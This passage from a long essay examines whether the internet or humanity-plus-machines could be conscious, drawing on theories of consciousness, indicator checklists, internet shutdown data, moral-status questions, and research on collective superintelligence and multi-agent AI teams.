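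The internet easily meets the first condition. The second is much harder to meet, because engineers have spent decades removing bottlenecks from the network, and a new web page doesn't displace an old one. Some parts of the internet broadcast and others select, but I can't find one that does both for the whole internet. A newly announced route reaches routers nearly everywhere, but it doesn't have to compete for a place, since their tables have room for almost all routes. Topics do compete for a place on a social network's trending list, which has room for only a few, but the list doesn't reach most people online or the machines that run banks.

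People have limited attention, of course. With billions of people online, that makes billions of small stages.

### Beigi and Heylighen's conscious web

Heylighen and Shima Beigi made the fullest attempt to find a single stage online, in two papers. *Collective Consciousness Supported by the Web* (Beigi and Heylighen, 2021) defines the "noosphere", Teilhard de Chardin's word, as the conscious level of the web, where people hold worldwide conversations about shared problems. The other paper sets out the comparison with a brain, and P2P Foundation's *Noospheric Consciousness* reproduces long passages from it.

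They draw on integrated information theory, adaptive resonance theory and global workspace theory. From all three they take the idea that a conscious thought is a self-sustaining pattern of activity that circulates long enough for the rest of the mind to examine it. In their comparison, people and programs are the neural circuits, and messages are the pulses between neurons. Most web activity is then subconscious, because you can order a pizza or download a book without anybody discussing how it works. An idea becomes conscious when people pass it around, question it and improve it. If it resonates enough, it ignites and circulates worldwide. Once people have settled the matter, the result goes into long-term memory, for example as a Wikipedia page, and the discussion can stop.

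Their main example is that in 2021 the global brain was consciously attending to COVID-19 but not to tuberculosis, although anyone could look up how to treat tuberculosis.

This contrast is less clear than it looks. Tuberculosis killed about 1.5 million people in 2020, and doctors, researchers and patients discussed it online. If circulation and scrutiny make an idea conscious, the ideas in those smaller discussions were conscious too. Beigi and Heylighen could reply that the discussions were the work of specialised modules. Workspace theory treats such work as unconscious, however sophisticated it is. But then an idea becomes conscious by reaching a workspace that the whole system shares, not just by being discussed.

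*Collective Consciousness Supported by the Web* also warns that ideas can settle into an attractor, a state that a system tends to return to after a disturbance. In the closed, "toxic" form, believers reject whatever contradicts their story and invent explanations for the gaps. Conspiracy theories are the standard example. The other paper adds cults and the ideology of the Soviet Union, which Beigi and Heylighen think collapsed because it couldn't absorb its accumulated inconsistencies. In the open form, people keep taking in new observations while holding on to the ideas that work, and science is their best example. To keep the discussion open, they hope for a further stage of "self-awareness", in which the discussion monitors and corrects itself. They see the debate about redesigning social media to reduce fake news and polarisation as an early sign of this.

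I think this is good advice about public debate whether or not the web is conscious, since people at a town meeting can also refuse to consider new evidence. But the warning is a problem for the claim that the web has a single workspace. In a workspace, the winning content is supposed to keep its rivals out, but a conspiracy theory can thrive online for years alongside the science that refutes it.

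### What the world attended to in early 2020

The early COVID-19 pandemic is about as good an example of worldwide attention as proponents of a planetary mind could cite. By 11 March 2020, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, people in nearly every country were reading about the same virus.

But people read very different things about the virus. American health officials were still telling the public not to buy masks when most people in Hong Kong were already wearing them. In China, censors had deleted posts about Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues about the virus and then died of it. In Britain, some people blamed 5G phone masts, and a few set fire to them. Nobody had to reconcile these versions before acting on them. Other subjects also continued to draw large audiences. In late March, tens of millions of people were watching *Tiger King*, a documentary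 series about private zoos.

The best evidence that the internet has a global workspace is the publication of the COVID-19 virus's genome, which most people never looked at. Scientists posted the genome, about 30,000 letters long, on an open website on 11 January 2020. Within days, a laboratory in Berlin had used it to develop a test and Moderna had used it to design a vaccine. This was much like the broadcast that workspace theory describes, because one short message reached many specialists and each did something different with it.

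But it was a broadcast to laboratories. The modules in a workspace need a common "language", as Butlin and colleagues put it, and most people online, unlike virologists, can't make sense of a genome. I think many audiences attended separately to related things, and some groups of specialists had something like a workspace of their own. Butlin and colleagues say it is hard to know what the theory implies for a system with several workspaces, or with one that reaches only some of its modules. Even if a workspace like the virologists' were enough, the candidate for consciousness would be that group rather than the whole planet.

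### Signals that come back

Recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed for vision, requires less. When you look at something, signals first pass forward through the visual areas, which pick out features such as edges and colours. This alone doesn't produce conscious vision. If the stimulus is strong enough, later areas send signals back to earlier ones, and the exchange organises the features into a scene, with objects standing out from a background. According to the theory, this is enough for conscious vision, even if the information doesn't reach the whole brain.

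The internet is full of return signals, such as those used in congestion control, but these loops don't organise anything into a scene. Weather forecasting comes closer. Forecasting centres gather readings from satellites, ships and ground stations around the world, compare them with what the last forecast predicted, and correct their picture of the atmosphere. This feedback helps produce a coherent picture of much of the planet. But each centre builds its own picture on its own computers, and under Lamme's theory the right activity in a limited region can be enough for consciousness. So if any machine here is a candidate under the theory, it is the forecaster's supercomputer rather than the network that brings it the data. Lamme has also suggested a biological reading, in which feedback matters because of what it does to living brain tissue, and this would rule out all machines.

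Adaptive resonance theory, developed by the neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg, adds the condition that incoming signals must match the brain's expectations well enough for the two to reinforce each other. Grossberg identifies consciousness with resonant states of this kind. If the match is poor, the brain drops its guess and searches for a better one, as when someone mistakes a coat on a door for a burglar and then recognizes the coat.

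Online communities amplify stories that match what they already believe, but the network has no general way of dropping a bad guess. Beigi and Heylighen's closed pattern is roughly what one would expect without such a mechanism. Something can also spread without resonating. If ten million people each pass on a joke once, the joke has travelled a long way, but their reactions may never have come back to change it.

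### Knowing what one is attending to

According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the mind also represents itself as being in that state. One version, perceptual reality monitoring, concerns activity in the visual system, which can come from the eyes, from imagination or from random noise. In this theory, the activity contributes to what you consciously see only if a monitoring mechanism labels it as reliable and that label feeds into a general system for forming beliefs and deciding what to do.

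Butlin and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham that supporters often cite. Lau and Passingham briefly showed people shapes, followed by a second image that made the shapes harder to see. People identified the shapes equally well in two conditions, but in one of them they more often said they had seen the shape rather than guessed. If awareness can differ like this while performance stays the same, even an internet that answered every question correctly might not be aware of anything.

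A spam filter, which labels messages as genuine or junk, is probably the closest thing online to a reality monitor. But the label affects only one person's mailbox. It can't contribute to beliefs held by the internet as a whole, because the internet has no procedure for forming such beliefs.

According to attention schema theory, which the neuroscientist Michael Graziano developed, the brain has a simplified model of its own attention, which helps it control attention much as a model of the body helps it move an arm. Social media companies have programs that predict what each user will look at next and choose what to show them. These programs both model and control attention, so I think they are the part of the internet that most closely matches any of these theories. But an attention schema represents the attention of the system it belongs to, while these programs make separate predictions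 about hundreds of millions of users. Counting the users as parts of the system doesn't fully remove this difference, since a set of predictions about the parts isn't a model of what the whole is attending to.

Heylighen placed a similar emphasis on control some years before his papers with Beigi. In *Unknown internet 2*, a New Scientist piece, Brooks (2009) reports Heylighen's view that consciousness is a set of mechanisms that make information processing more efficient by controlling which processes get the most resources. Heylighen therefore thought making the internet conscious would be a matter of "fine-tuning and increasing control" rather than a leap to something wholly different. The internet would look for gaps in its own knowledge and fill them, and at first we probably wouldn't notice much difference. He said this could happen within a decade if people put as much effort into it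 as they had into social networking sites. People didn't put in that much effort, so his forecast was never properly tested.

This sense of "conscious" is close to what Block calls access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and for controlling action. It isn't phenomenal consciousness, at least not without further argument. It may be even weaker than Block's notion. Like the definition in the Brussels FAQ, it would cover many ordinary control systems, such as the program in every laptop that allocates processor time to other programs. Brooks also quotes Goertzel as saying that the internet might already have a degree of consciousness, which is quite plausible in Heylighen's sense of the word.

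### Being alive

Some scientists think that all of these theories leave out the body. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that a brain's most basic job is to keep its body alive by predicting and regulating things like blood pressure and temperature, and that our feelings are rooted in this work. Bjorn Merker's midbrain theory also emphasizes the body. According to Merker, parts of the midbrain and nearby regions combine an animal's position and movements with its current needs, so that a thirsty animal on the run can choose where to go. He thinks this is enough for experience, even without a cortex.

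The internet doesn't move from place to place or get thirsty. Data centres regulate their temperature, and a cooling failure can shut one down, but its traffic goes elsewhere until the owner repairs it. A living body also continually rebuilds itself from what it eats, whereas people build and replace the internet's machines.

If consciousness belongs only to living organisms, humanity together with its machines would have to be alive as a whole to be conscious. It looks like a better candidate than the machines alone because it includes some eight billion living bodies, but having living parts doesn't establish that the whole is alive. Each body keeps itself at about 37°C, for example, but nothing regulates the temperature of humanity.

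### Scoring the internet on fourteen indicators

Scientists disagree about which theory of consciousness is right, so Butlin and colleagues suggest using many at once. They list 14 indicators, each of which is necessary for consciousness according to at least one theory or its supporters. The more of them an AI system has, the more likely it is to be conscious. How much an indicator counts depends on how closely the system's processes match the theory, how good the evidence for the theory is, and how confident one is in computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are necessary and sufficient for consciousness. They adopt this view as a working assumption, so they leave out integrated information theory, which is incompatible with it.

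They also distrust tests of behaviour, because a program that has learned from human writing can imitate a conscious person. Such tests would be even less useful for the internet, since a person may well be the one who answers if you ask it whether it is conscious.

In 2023 they found no strong candidate for consciousness among existing AI systems, but they saw no obvious barrier to building one. A follow-up, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), presents the method more formally, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) extends it to theories about physical causes and living bodies.

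The method works best when it is clear what the system is. With a network, one can find the indicators in quite different places:

| Indicator | A part of the internet that has it or comes close | Does the whole have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in processing input | Speech-recognition programs | Arguably |
| Organised perception of a scene | Driverless cars | No |
| Specialised modules working in parallel | Almost any large website | Yes |
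| Limited workspace with selective attention | Experimental AI programs | No |
| Broadcast to all modules | Experimental AI programs | No |
| Consulting modules one after another | AI agents that call on other programs | No |
| Perception that can also arise from imagination or noise | Image generators | No |
| Monitoring that separates reliable perception from noise | Programs that discard faulty sensor readings | No |
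| Beliefs and choices guided by that monitoring | Some AI agents, arguably | No |
| Smooth, sparse coding of qualities such as colour | Neural networks that compare images | No |
| A predictive model of its own attention | Experimental AI programs | No |
| Predictive coding of input | Video compression, which predicts frames and stores the differences | No |
| Learning from feedback in order to pursue goals | Game-playing programs | No |
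| A model of how its actions change what it senses | Robots with an internet connection | No |

The internet has roughly all 14 indicators by the middle column's standard, but only one or two by the last column's. The last column is the right one to use, because a driverless car in Phoenix and a chess program in Oslo don't together make a mind that sees and plans. The choice matters even more if users are included, because each of them has a workspace, a body and goals. By the middle column's standard, humanity would have all the indicators just because it contains people.

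*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI between indicators, which concern the mechanisms that might produce consciousness, and the question of whether there is a subject at all and where it begins and ends. One can often postpone that question for a single program running on one machine, but for the internet it has to come first.

Another difficulty is turning a score into a probability. *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* sets out the standard rule:

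odds after seeing the indicator = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the indicator is in a conscious system than in an unconscious one. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds that some network is conscious start at 1 to 999. If the ratio is 10, the probability rises from 0.1% to about 1%. If it is 1.1, the probability hardly changes. Measuring the ratio would require comparing conscious networks with unconscious ones, and nobody has a network known to be conscious. When we judge other mammals, we can at least start from ourselves, because their brains are much like ours.

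### The 2025 test of two theories

The weight we give the indicators should also depend on how well the theories do in experiments on people. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious test so far. Supporters of the two theories, including Dehaene, Tononi and Koch, agreed in advance on what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data.

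The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to watch for particular targets, but most pictures were not targets, which helped to separate seeing a picture from responding to it. The researchers recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging in 120 people, magnetic sensors in 102, and electrodes inside the skulls of 34 epilepsy patients.

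| | Integrated information theory predicted | Workspace theory predicted | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain represents what a person sees | Best at the back of the brain | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back clearly showed which way a face was turned |
| How the experience lasts | Activity at the back for as long as the picture is there | A burst in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appears and another when it disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration; none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts |
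| Which areas work together | Lasting synchrony within the back | Brief synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and areas that respond to faces or objects | No lasting synchrony at the back; the planned measure supported neither theory, and an exploratory one fitted workspace theory better |

The missing second burst is a serious problem for workspace theory, since people notice when a picture disappears, and the same methods detected such bursts elsewhere in the brain. The lack of lasting synchrony is the main problem for integrated information theory, although few electrodes covered the earliest visual areas. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* says more bluntly that neither central prediction survived intact. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues,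 2026) sets out plans to test both theories in mice and non-human primates.

The experiment doesn't refute the idea of a workspace made of people and computers, because it tested claims about particular brain regions. Ferrante and colleagues point out that supporters could change those claims and keep the computational or mathematical core of their theory, which is the only part that could apply to a network. But the core gets much of its credibility from successful predictions about brains, so fewer successful predictions should also make us less confident in a verdict on the internet that relies on either theory alone.

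### How much depends on the theory?

Theories of consciousness disagree about what a conscious system needs, but today's internet as a whole seems to lack something important under each of them. One can still reach a yes by defining consciousness as Heylighen did in 2009, or by reading a theory very loosely. For example, if any shared space with limited room counts as a workspace, then a village with a notice board has a workspace. Butlin and colleagues admit that we can't tell from experiments on humans how loosely to read the theories, so this choice can matter as much as the choice of theory.

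The theories differ much more about a network that somebody might build. If workspace theory is right, engineers could in principle build a conscious network by connecting many specialised programs to one small shared workspace and having all of them use whatever was in it. Higher-order theories would also require the network to keep track of which of its own perceptions it could trust. Under integrated information theory, new software wouldn't help, and the hardware would have to be different. If only living bodies can be conscious, no way of connecting computers would make them conscious.

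## What would follow if the claim were true or false

Theories of consciousness can't yet settle the question. The consequences of an answer depend on the version of the claim. Some versions make testable predictions about the network. Others would mainly change how people ought to treat it. A few would change nothing, because they only rename facts that nobody disputes.

### What each version predicts

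| If the network has | What would be different | Could anyone tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Collective intelligence | People joined by it would solve problems that the same people couldn't solve separately | Yes, by comparing the two |
| Aims of its own | It would keep working towards something that its users, companies and governments didn't want, and would try another way when one failed | Probably, with good enough records |
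| Experiences | Some things would feel good or bad to it, though it might behave exactly as before | Only with a theory that links feelings to something measurable |

Some online projects clearly have collective intelligence, as the RSA-129 volunteers did.

A test of whether the internet is an agent has to rule out the aims of everyone involved as an explanation. Suppose the owners of the world's undersea cables all decided to abandon a remote island, yet new links to it kept appearing that no contract, subsidy or government plan could explain. A planetary agent would then be a serious hypothesis.

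A conscious internet might send the same packets along the same routes as an unconscious one. The claim that it is conscious would still be meaningful. It matters enormously to a paralysed patient whether they are awake during surgery, even though they may look the same either way.

Other claims only rename what we already know. A commentary in Science 2.0 on Goertzel's suggestion that the internet might be slightly conscious lists what engineers were already building, including networks that route around faults and search engines that better identify what people want. It concludes that whether to call the result self-aware is "a question of semantics". If a believer and a sceptic expect the network to do the same things next year, they probably disagree only about a word. The word can still mislead people, which was Dennett's complaint about calling a country conscious.

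### The search for an internet intelligence

Kelly wanted evidence, but he thought a mind on this scale might be hard to notice. In *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, he compared it to the Ents in *The Lord of the Rings*, who take hours to say hello. He proposed a research programme called the Search for Internet Intelligence (Sii), modelled on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

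Kelly saw that SETI's methods wouldn't work on the internet. Astronomers look for signals that nature wouldn't produce, such as rapid pulses of laser light. These would stand out against the sky but not on the internet, where nearly everything is artificial.

Allen Tough, a SETI theorist, gave Kelly two other ideas. The intelligence might already have a web page about its origins and plans, or people could post an invitation for it to make contact. Kelly doubted that a newborn mind would start by publishing its biography, and preferred to look for the mind's map of itself.

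The results of Tough's methods would also be hard to interpret. Silence would prove nothing, since he accepted that the intelligence might be choosing to hide. A reply would prove little more, because anyone can now set up a chatbot to answer such an invitation. To be convincing, the reply would have to contain information that no person or ordinary program could have, such as when several unrelated networks were about to fail.

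### Malformed packets

Kelly's figures for malformed packets, some of which he thought might be signals from the network itself, match those in Bykova (2002), in *Statistical Analysis of Malformed Packets and their Origins in the Modern Internet*, a master's thesis from Ohio University. Bykova examined packet headers, which contain addresses and other delivery information, on two links. On the university's main link, 62,287 of about 248 million packets looked abnormal. She sorted them by probable cause:

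| Probable cause | Packets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 47,234 | 75.8% |
| Wrong settings | 11,096 | 17.8% |
| Unknown | 3,115 | 5.0% |
| Nothing wrong after all | 451 | 0.7% |
| Badly written software | 372 | 0.6% |
| Attackers, or replies to their attacks | 19 | 0.03% |

Bykova called packets "unknown" when she couldn't determine whether they came from an attacker or from something else, but Kelly wrote that they came from neither attackers nor bugs. The unknown packets made up about one in 80,000 of all the packets on the link.

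Almost any attempt to sort messy data leaves some of it unclassified, and how much depends partly on the investigator's methods. Bykova, for example, ignored what the packets contained. Failing to trace a packet to a sender doesn't show that the network itself created it. The unclassified packets would support Kelly's idea only if they were more likely to appear on a thinking network than on an unthinking one. Faulty software and undetected attacks would produce a few thousand of them even on an unthinking network.

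Malformed packets are also a strange place to look for thoughts, because the machines that receive them usually discard them. Better evidence would be packets that shared a pattern despite coming from machines with different owners and software, and that changed what the rest of the network did.

A much larger anomaly appeared in 2026, when Iran's government twice cut the country off from the internet. After access returned each time, scans found more than three million machines in Iran, about 3.6 times as many as before. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) reports that around 89% of these machines were sending empty replies from the same port. The researchers probed every address in 20 blocks and got replies even from addresses that can't belong to any machine. A device at Iran's international gateway was generating the replies.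 The researchers found this ordinary cause by testing a specific explanation.

### Disturbing a brain and measuring the response

Doctors also need to know whether patients who can't speak or move are conscious. One method that doesn't depend on the patient's behaviour uses a coil held against the head to send a magnetic pulse, which causes a brief current in the cortex. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response.

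According to Tononi and Koch's summary of the results, which List quotes, activity in a conscious person spreads widely, and different areas become active and inactive at different times. When consciousness fades, the response either stays close to the coil or spreads in a simple, uniform pattern.

In 2013, Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and their colleagues turned this into a number, the perturbational complexity index. The method works roughly like this:

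1. Repeat the pulse many times and average the recordings, so that unrelated activity cancels out.
2. For each area at each moment, write 1 if the activity is clearly above its usual level and 0 if it isn't.
3. Compress the resulting grid, as a computer compresses a file, and measure how much information is left.

A response in one small area gives a grid that is almost all zeros, which compresses well. A uniform response also compresses well, because the same pattern repeats. A varied response compresses badly and gets a high score on the index. According to Tononi and Koch, the index was lower in every kind of unconsciousness and high in every conscious person tested by 2015.

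Researchers could try something similar with the internet. They shouldn't disconnect a country for an experiment, but they could use the disruptions that governments and careless engineers sometimes cause. They could record traffic in each region every minute, mark where it departed from what was normal for that time of the week, and compress the result.

| What happens after a disturbance | What it means in a brain | What it would favour online |
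|---|---|---|
| The effects stay nearby | Consciousness has faded | Many loosely joined systems |
| The effects spread, but every part reacts in the same way | Consciousness has faded | Many systems following the same rule |
| The effects spread, and the parts react differently and affect one another | The person is conscious | One integrated system |

The last result would be evidence for one mind, but not proof. The world economy also responds in complicated ways when the price of oil rises. Scientists trust the index because they have tested it on people whose consciousness they could judge in other ways, and they have no such check for a network.

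### A shutdown and an outage

Iran's second shutdown is a good test case because it was so severe. It began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked the country. Cloudflare (2026) saw traffic from Iran, which has about 90 million people, fall to well under 1% of its previous level. Access began to return on 26 May.

Routing in the rest of the world barely changed. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that more than 80% of Iran's address blocks stayed in the global routing tables throughout, and the share rose only from 85.9% to 86.1% when access returned. Routers abroad still listed routes to a country whose gateway was discarding nearly every packet. Similarly, Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026) report in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* that about 98% of the country's older-style addresses, which carry most of its traffic, still had routes, but only about 3% of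 probes got an answer.

The effects of this disturbance seem to have stayed nearby, but Iran's gateway kept announcing the routes, so routers elsewhere had no route changes to react to. In 2019, the gateway withdrew many of its routes, and the share of blocks in the global tables fell from 85% to 55%. The 2026 result therefore shows how little routing depends on whether packets arrive, but not how people and programs elsewhere responded.

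Some people did respond to Iran's shutdowns. Aceto and colleagues describe Snowflake, a system that lets volunteers use their browsers as temporary relays for people in censored countries. During the June 2025 shutdown, efforts to get around the restrictions helped millions of Iranians keep some access. The volunteers wanted Iranians to have access and the government didn't, which is enough to explain what happened without supposing that the network defended itself, as Kelly expected a smart superorganism to do. When access returned in May 2026, it came back in one coordinated step at the gateway, not through the network repairing itself.

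An outage in Germany's part of the domain name system gave a different result. On 5 May 2026, DENIC, which manages names ending in .de, published broken digital signatures. Computers that look up names and check those signatures rejected the answers, and Cloudflare reports that millions of domains became unreachable. Cloudflare's lookup service reduced the damage by reusing old answers it had stored. The effects were much the same inside and outside Germany, because the computers were applying the same rule to the same bad data. This is closer to the uniform response of an unconscious brain than to the varied response of a conscious one.

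Failures at large companies suggest that the internet is more tightly connected than its design implies. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes a Microsoft outage in November that lasted more than 24 hours and affected schools, police departments and governments, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. But much of this dependence is one-way, since Microsoft's servers would keep running if one of those schools closed.

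These cases give only a rough idea of what the full test would show, since nobody has calculated the index for them. A three-month shutdown is also more like removing part of a brain than giving it a brief pulse. Shutdowns during school exams would be better. IT Brief UK reports that Sudan had ten outages between 13 and 23 April 2026, in a fixed daily pattern. Researchers could average the responses to these, as they do with repeated pulses. If distant regions reacted in varied ways that recurred each time and depended on one another, the case for one integrated system would be much stronger.

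### If the internet could feel

A conscious internet would have moral status, meaning that what happened to it would matter for its own sake. But we would hardly know how to treat it well. Koch compared a power failure to pain, but for all we know it would be more like falling asleep. We can tell when a rabbit is in pain because it flinches and protects the injured part, and its nerves are much like ours. We have no similar evidence of whether a network would prefer more traffic or less.

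Uncertainty about whether the network can suffer matters less when a shutdown also hurts people. Sahebi (2026), in *The Internet Returned. Normalcy Did Not*, argues that restoring access hasn't repaired the psychological damage the shutdown did to Iranians. That damage is a strong reason not to cut people off, even if the network can't suffer.

Harder cases arise when disconnecting machines helps people. Engineers may need to isolate a hospital's computers to stop an attack from spreading. If the network were conscious, they might have to weigh its pain against the patients' safety without knowing how much pain it felt, if any. It would be unreasonable to let the attack continue because of a guess about what the network feels.

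Whether groups are conscious would also affect the argument about their rights. List and Pettit think that group agents should be responsible for what they do but shouldn't have the same rights as people. For example, they think an oil company should be held responsible for its spills, but any rights it has must ultimately serve individuals. List worries that this difference in rights is hard to justify if companies and people are agents in the same sense.

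List illustrates the problem with *Citizens United*, the 2010 case in which the US Supreme Court extended some free-speech rights in political campaigns to companies and other associations. He answers that only a being capable of consciousness can have rights for its own sake, and he thinks groups have little or no consciousness.

If he is wrong about that, companies could no longer be denied such rights on this ground alone. That wouldn't mean they should have all the rights of a person, since mice are presumably conscious and nobody thinks they should vote. If the internet were conscious, it would also be unclear who could speak for it. A company or government could claim to speak for the internet while promoting its own interests, and the claim would be very hard to disprove.

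### If it had aims but felt nothing

An agent without feelings couldn't suffer, so shutting it down wouldn't wrong it, though doing so might harm the people who relied on it. The main concerns would be what the agent was trying to do and whether anyone could change that. List and Pettit want especially strict checks on group agents, and the case for such checks would be even stronger if the agent spanned the planet.

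A planetary agent would be difficult to hold responsible. When a court fines a company, the company's board can change its policy, but a planetary agent would have no obvious board, and its users would pay the fine, including those who had opposed what it did. To influence its aims, people would have to find out how those aims formed and then change that process. For instance, if the aims came from the rules that platforms use to choose what people see, regulators could require different rules.

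Recognising such an agent too readily also carries a risk. A company could blame "the network" for harm when its own managers had made the important decisions. A group's responsibility shouldn't cancel that of its members. If a firm causes an oil spill, we can blame both the firm and the manager who ignored the warnings.

### If it is neither

If the internet has no aims or feelings of its own, responsibility stays with people, companies and governments, and it is often fairly clear which ones. Iran's shutdowns took place at a gateway run by a state company. In February 2026, a faulty clean-up program at Cloudflare withdrew about 1,100 blocks of addresses. Haranas notes that customers might not have recognised Cloudflare as the cause, but the company apologised and promised better safeguards.

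Other harms are harder to trace to anybody's decision. *Stewardship of Global Collective Behavior* (Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2021) argues that communication technology has changed how billions of people influence one another, and that there is no reason to expect good results by default. Animals that move in groups have had a long time to evolve ways of responding to their neighbours, whereas people have had only a few decades to adapt to the internet. The companies that design its platforms are also mostly trying to make money. The paper calls for the study of collective behaviour to become a "crisis discipline", like conservation biology, in which researchers have to give advice before they fully understand the system.

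Later research shows how such harm can happen. Smitha Milli and colleagues reported in 2025 that Twitter's ranking system, which selected posts likely to get a reaction, showed people more anger and more hostility towards political opponents than a chronological feed did. Users didn't prefer the political posts it chose for them. In another 2025 study, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the feeds of 1,256 people on X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 US election campaign. Increasing or reducing the amount of hostile political content people saw over ten days changed their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

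Two points isn't much for one person, but a platform can have hundreds of millions of users. Nobody has to intend the result. People react to posts that make them angry, the program shows them more of those posts in response, and writers notice what gets attention. Neither explaining this nor stopping it requires a planetary mind. The company can measure what its ranking does and change it. Once the company knows about the harm, its managers are responsible if they leave the system as it is.

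## What the question means for collective routes to superintelligence

Just as a ranking system can do harm without having a mind, a network might become extremely capable without one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed this possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to EA Forum's *collective superintelligence*, he defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".

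This definition sets a high bar. Companies, universities and governments are presumably cognitive systems too, so a network wouldn't meet it just by outperforming a clever person, or by excelling at a single job as the RSA-129 volunteers did. But because the definition is only about performance, a network could meet it without feeling anything, as long as its members were competent and worked together well.

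Bostrom also describes a speed superintelligence, which does what a person can do but much faster, and a quality superintelligence, which does things that people can't do at all. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's notes on his book, explains that a collective is best at tasks whose parts can be done at the same time. A collective can improve by gaining members or organising them better.

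Adding more members may not help much. In the discussion under those notes, one reader estimates that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much. The reader blames poor organisation, since scientists can't keep up with most of what others publish. Another reader, who did experiments on graphene, replies that the easy discoveries had already been made, and that each of their experiments had to be harder than the last. Both explanations could be right. The estimate also relies on lists of significant advances, which may include only a limited number of entries per century.

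According to *SRG 4*, from the same reading group, the better organisation Bostrom had in mind included better communication channels, well-aligned incentives, fewer bureaucratic failures and better ways of pooling information. He considered the internet as a whole a contender to become superintelligent through such improvements.

Bostrom also considers the "seemingly more fanciful idea that the internet might one day 'wake up'" and become "a virtual skull housing an emerging unified super-intellect". In a passage on organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*, he calls it at least conceivable that a web with plenty of computing power but missing one crucial ingredient could "blaze up with superintelligence" when that ingredient arrived. He is describing a sudden gain in ability, although "waking up" usually means becoming conscious. He also points out that a society with more collective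 intelligence isn't necessarily wiser or better off.

### What copies of one model can share

When Bostrom wrote, the intellects on the network were nearly all human. They now include AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser.

People in a group spend much of their time explaining things to one another. Bostrom doubted that even brain implants would change this, because each brain represents concepts in its own way and there is no standard format for transferring them. Copies of a language model have less of this problem because they have the same parameters and so represent concepts in the same way. Training the model once also trains every copy. *Superintelligence 5* adds that digital minds might share memories, and that duplication could give them well-aligned goals.

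*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) lists further advantages. Agents can exchange information very quickly, and one agent could in principle coordinate all the others without layers of managers. Developers have also published common protocols that let agents find tools and pass tasks to one another.

This weakens the objections that a planetary mind's parts communicate too slowly and have different goals, but it doesn't remove either. Today's agents mostly communicate in text, so an agent that has spent an hour on a problem has to compress what it learned into a message, which loses detail. Developers may eventually let models exchange their internal states directly, which would make communication more efficient.

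Identical training doesn't guarantee identical aims either. If a buyer and a seller each send a copy of the same model to negotiate, one copy will try to lower the price and the other to raise it. Agents from rival companies may have even less in common. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Schneider (2024) points out that companies and governments design AI services to compete with one another, and that nobody has authority over all of them.

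### How far can a task be split?

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours. A share s of the work can be divided equally among n agents, the rest has to happen in order, and each agent after the first adds c hours of coordination. The job then takes this many hours:

100 × (1 − s) + 100 × s ÷ n + c × (n − 1)

If s is 90% and c is half an hour, ten agents need 10 + 9 + 4.5 = 23.5 hours. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the job:

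| Share of the job that can be split | 10 agents, half an hour of coordination each | 100 agents, half an hour each | 100 agents, three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23.5 hours | 60.4 hours | 15.9 hours |
| 50% | 59.5 hours | 100 hours | 55.5 hours |
| 10% | 95.5 hours | 139.6 hours | 95.1 hours |

When coordination takes half an hour per agent, a hundred agents are slower than ten at every job in the table, and no faster than one at the half-divisible job. Copies of a single model might cut that to three minutes, and a hundred of them would then do very well at the first job. They would still be of little use for the last job, because 90 hours of it have to be done in order.

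In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared real single agents with four kinds of team. They used six sets of tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for 260 combinations in all. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately. In the second, they debated. In the third, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results, and the fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget, so a team couldn't win just by using more computation.

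| Task | Success rate of single agents | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70% |

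(The changes are relative, so the best teams at financial analysis succeeded 63.1% of the time.)

On average, teams of agents did 0.3% worse than single agents. Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could follow the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. Teams were poorly suited to planning tasks, such as making a wall in Minecraft. A single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and had another check supplies that everyone could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary.

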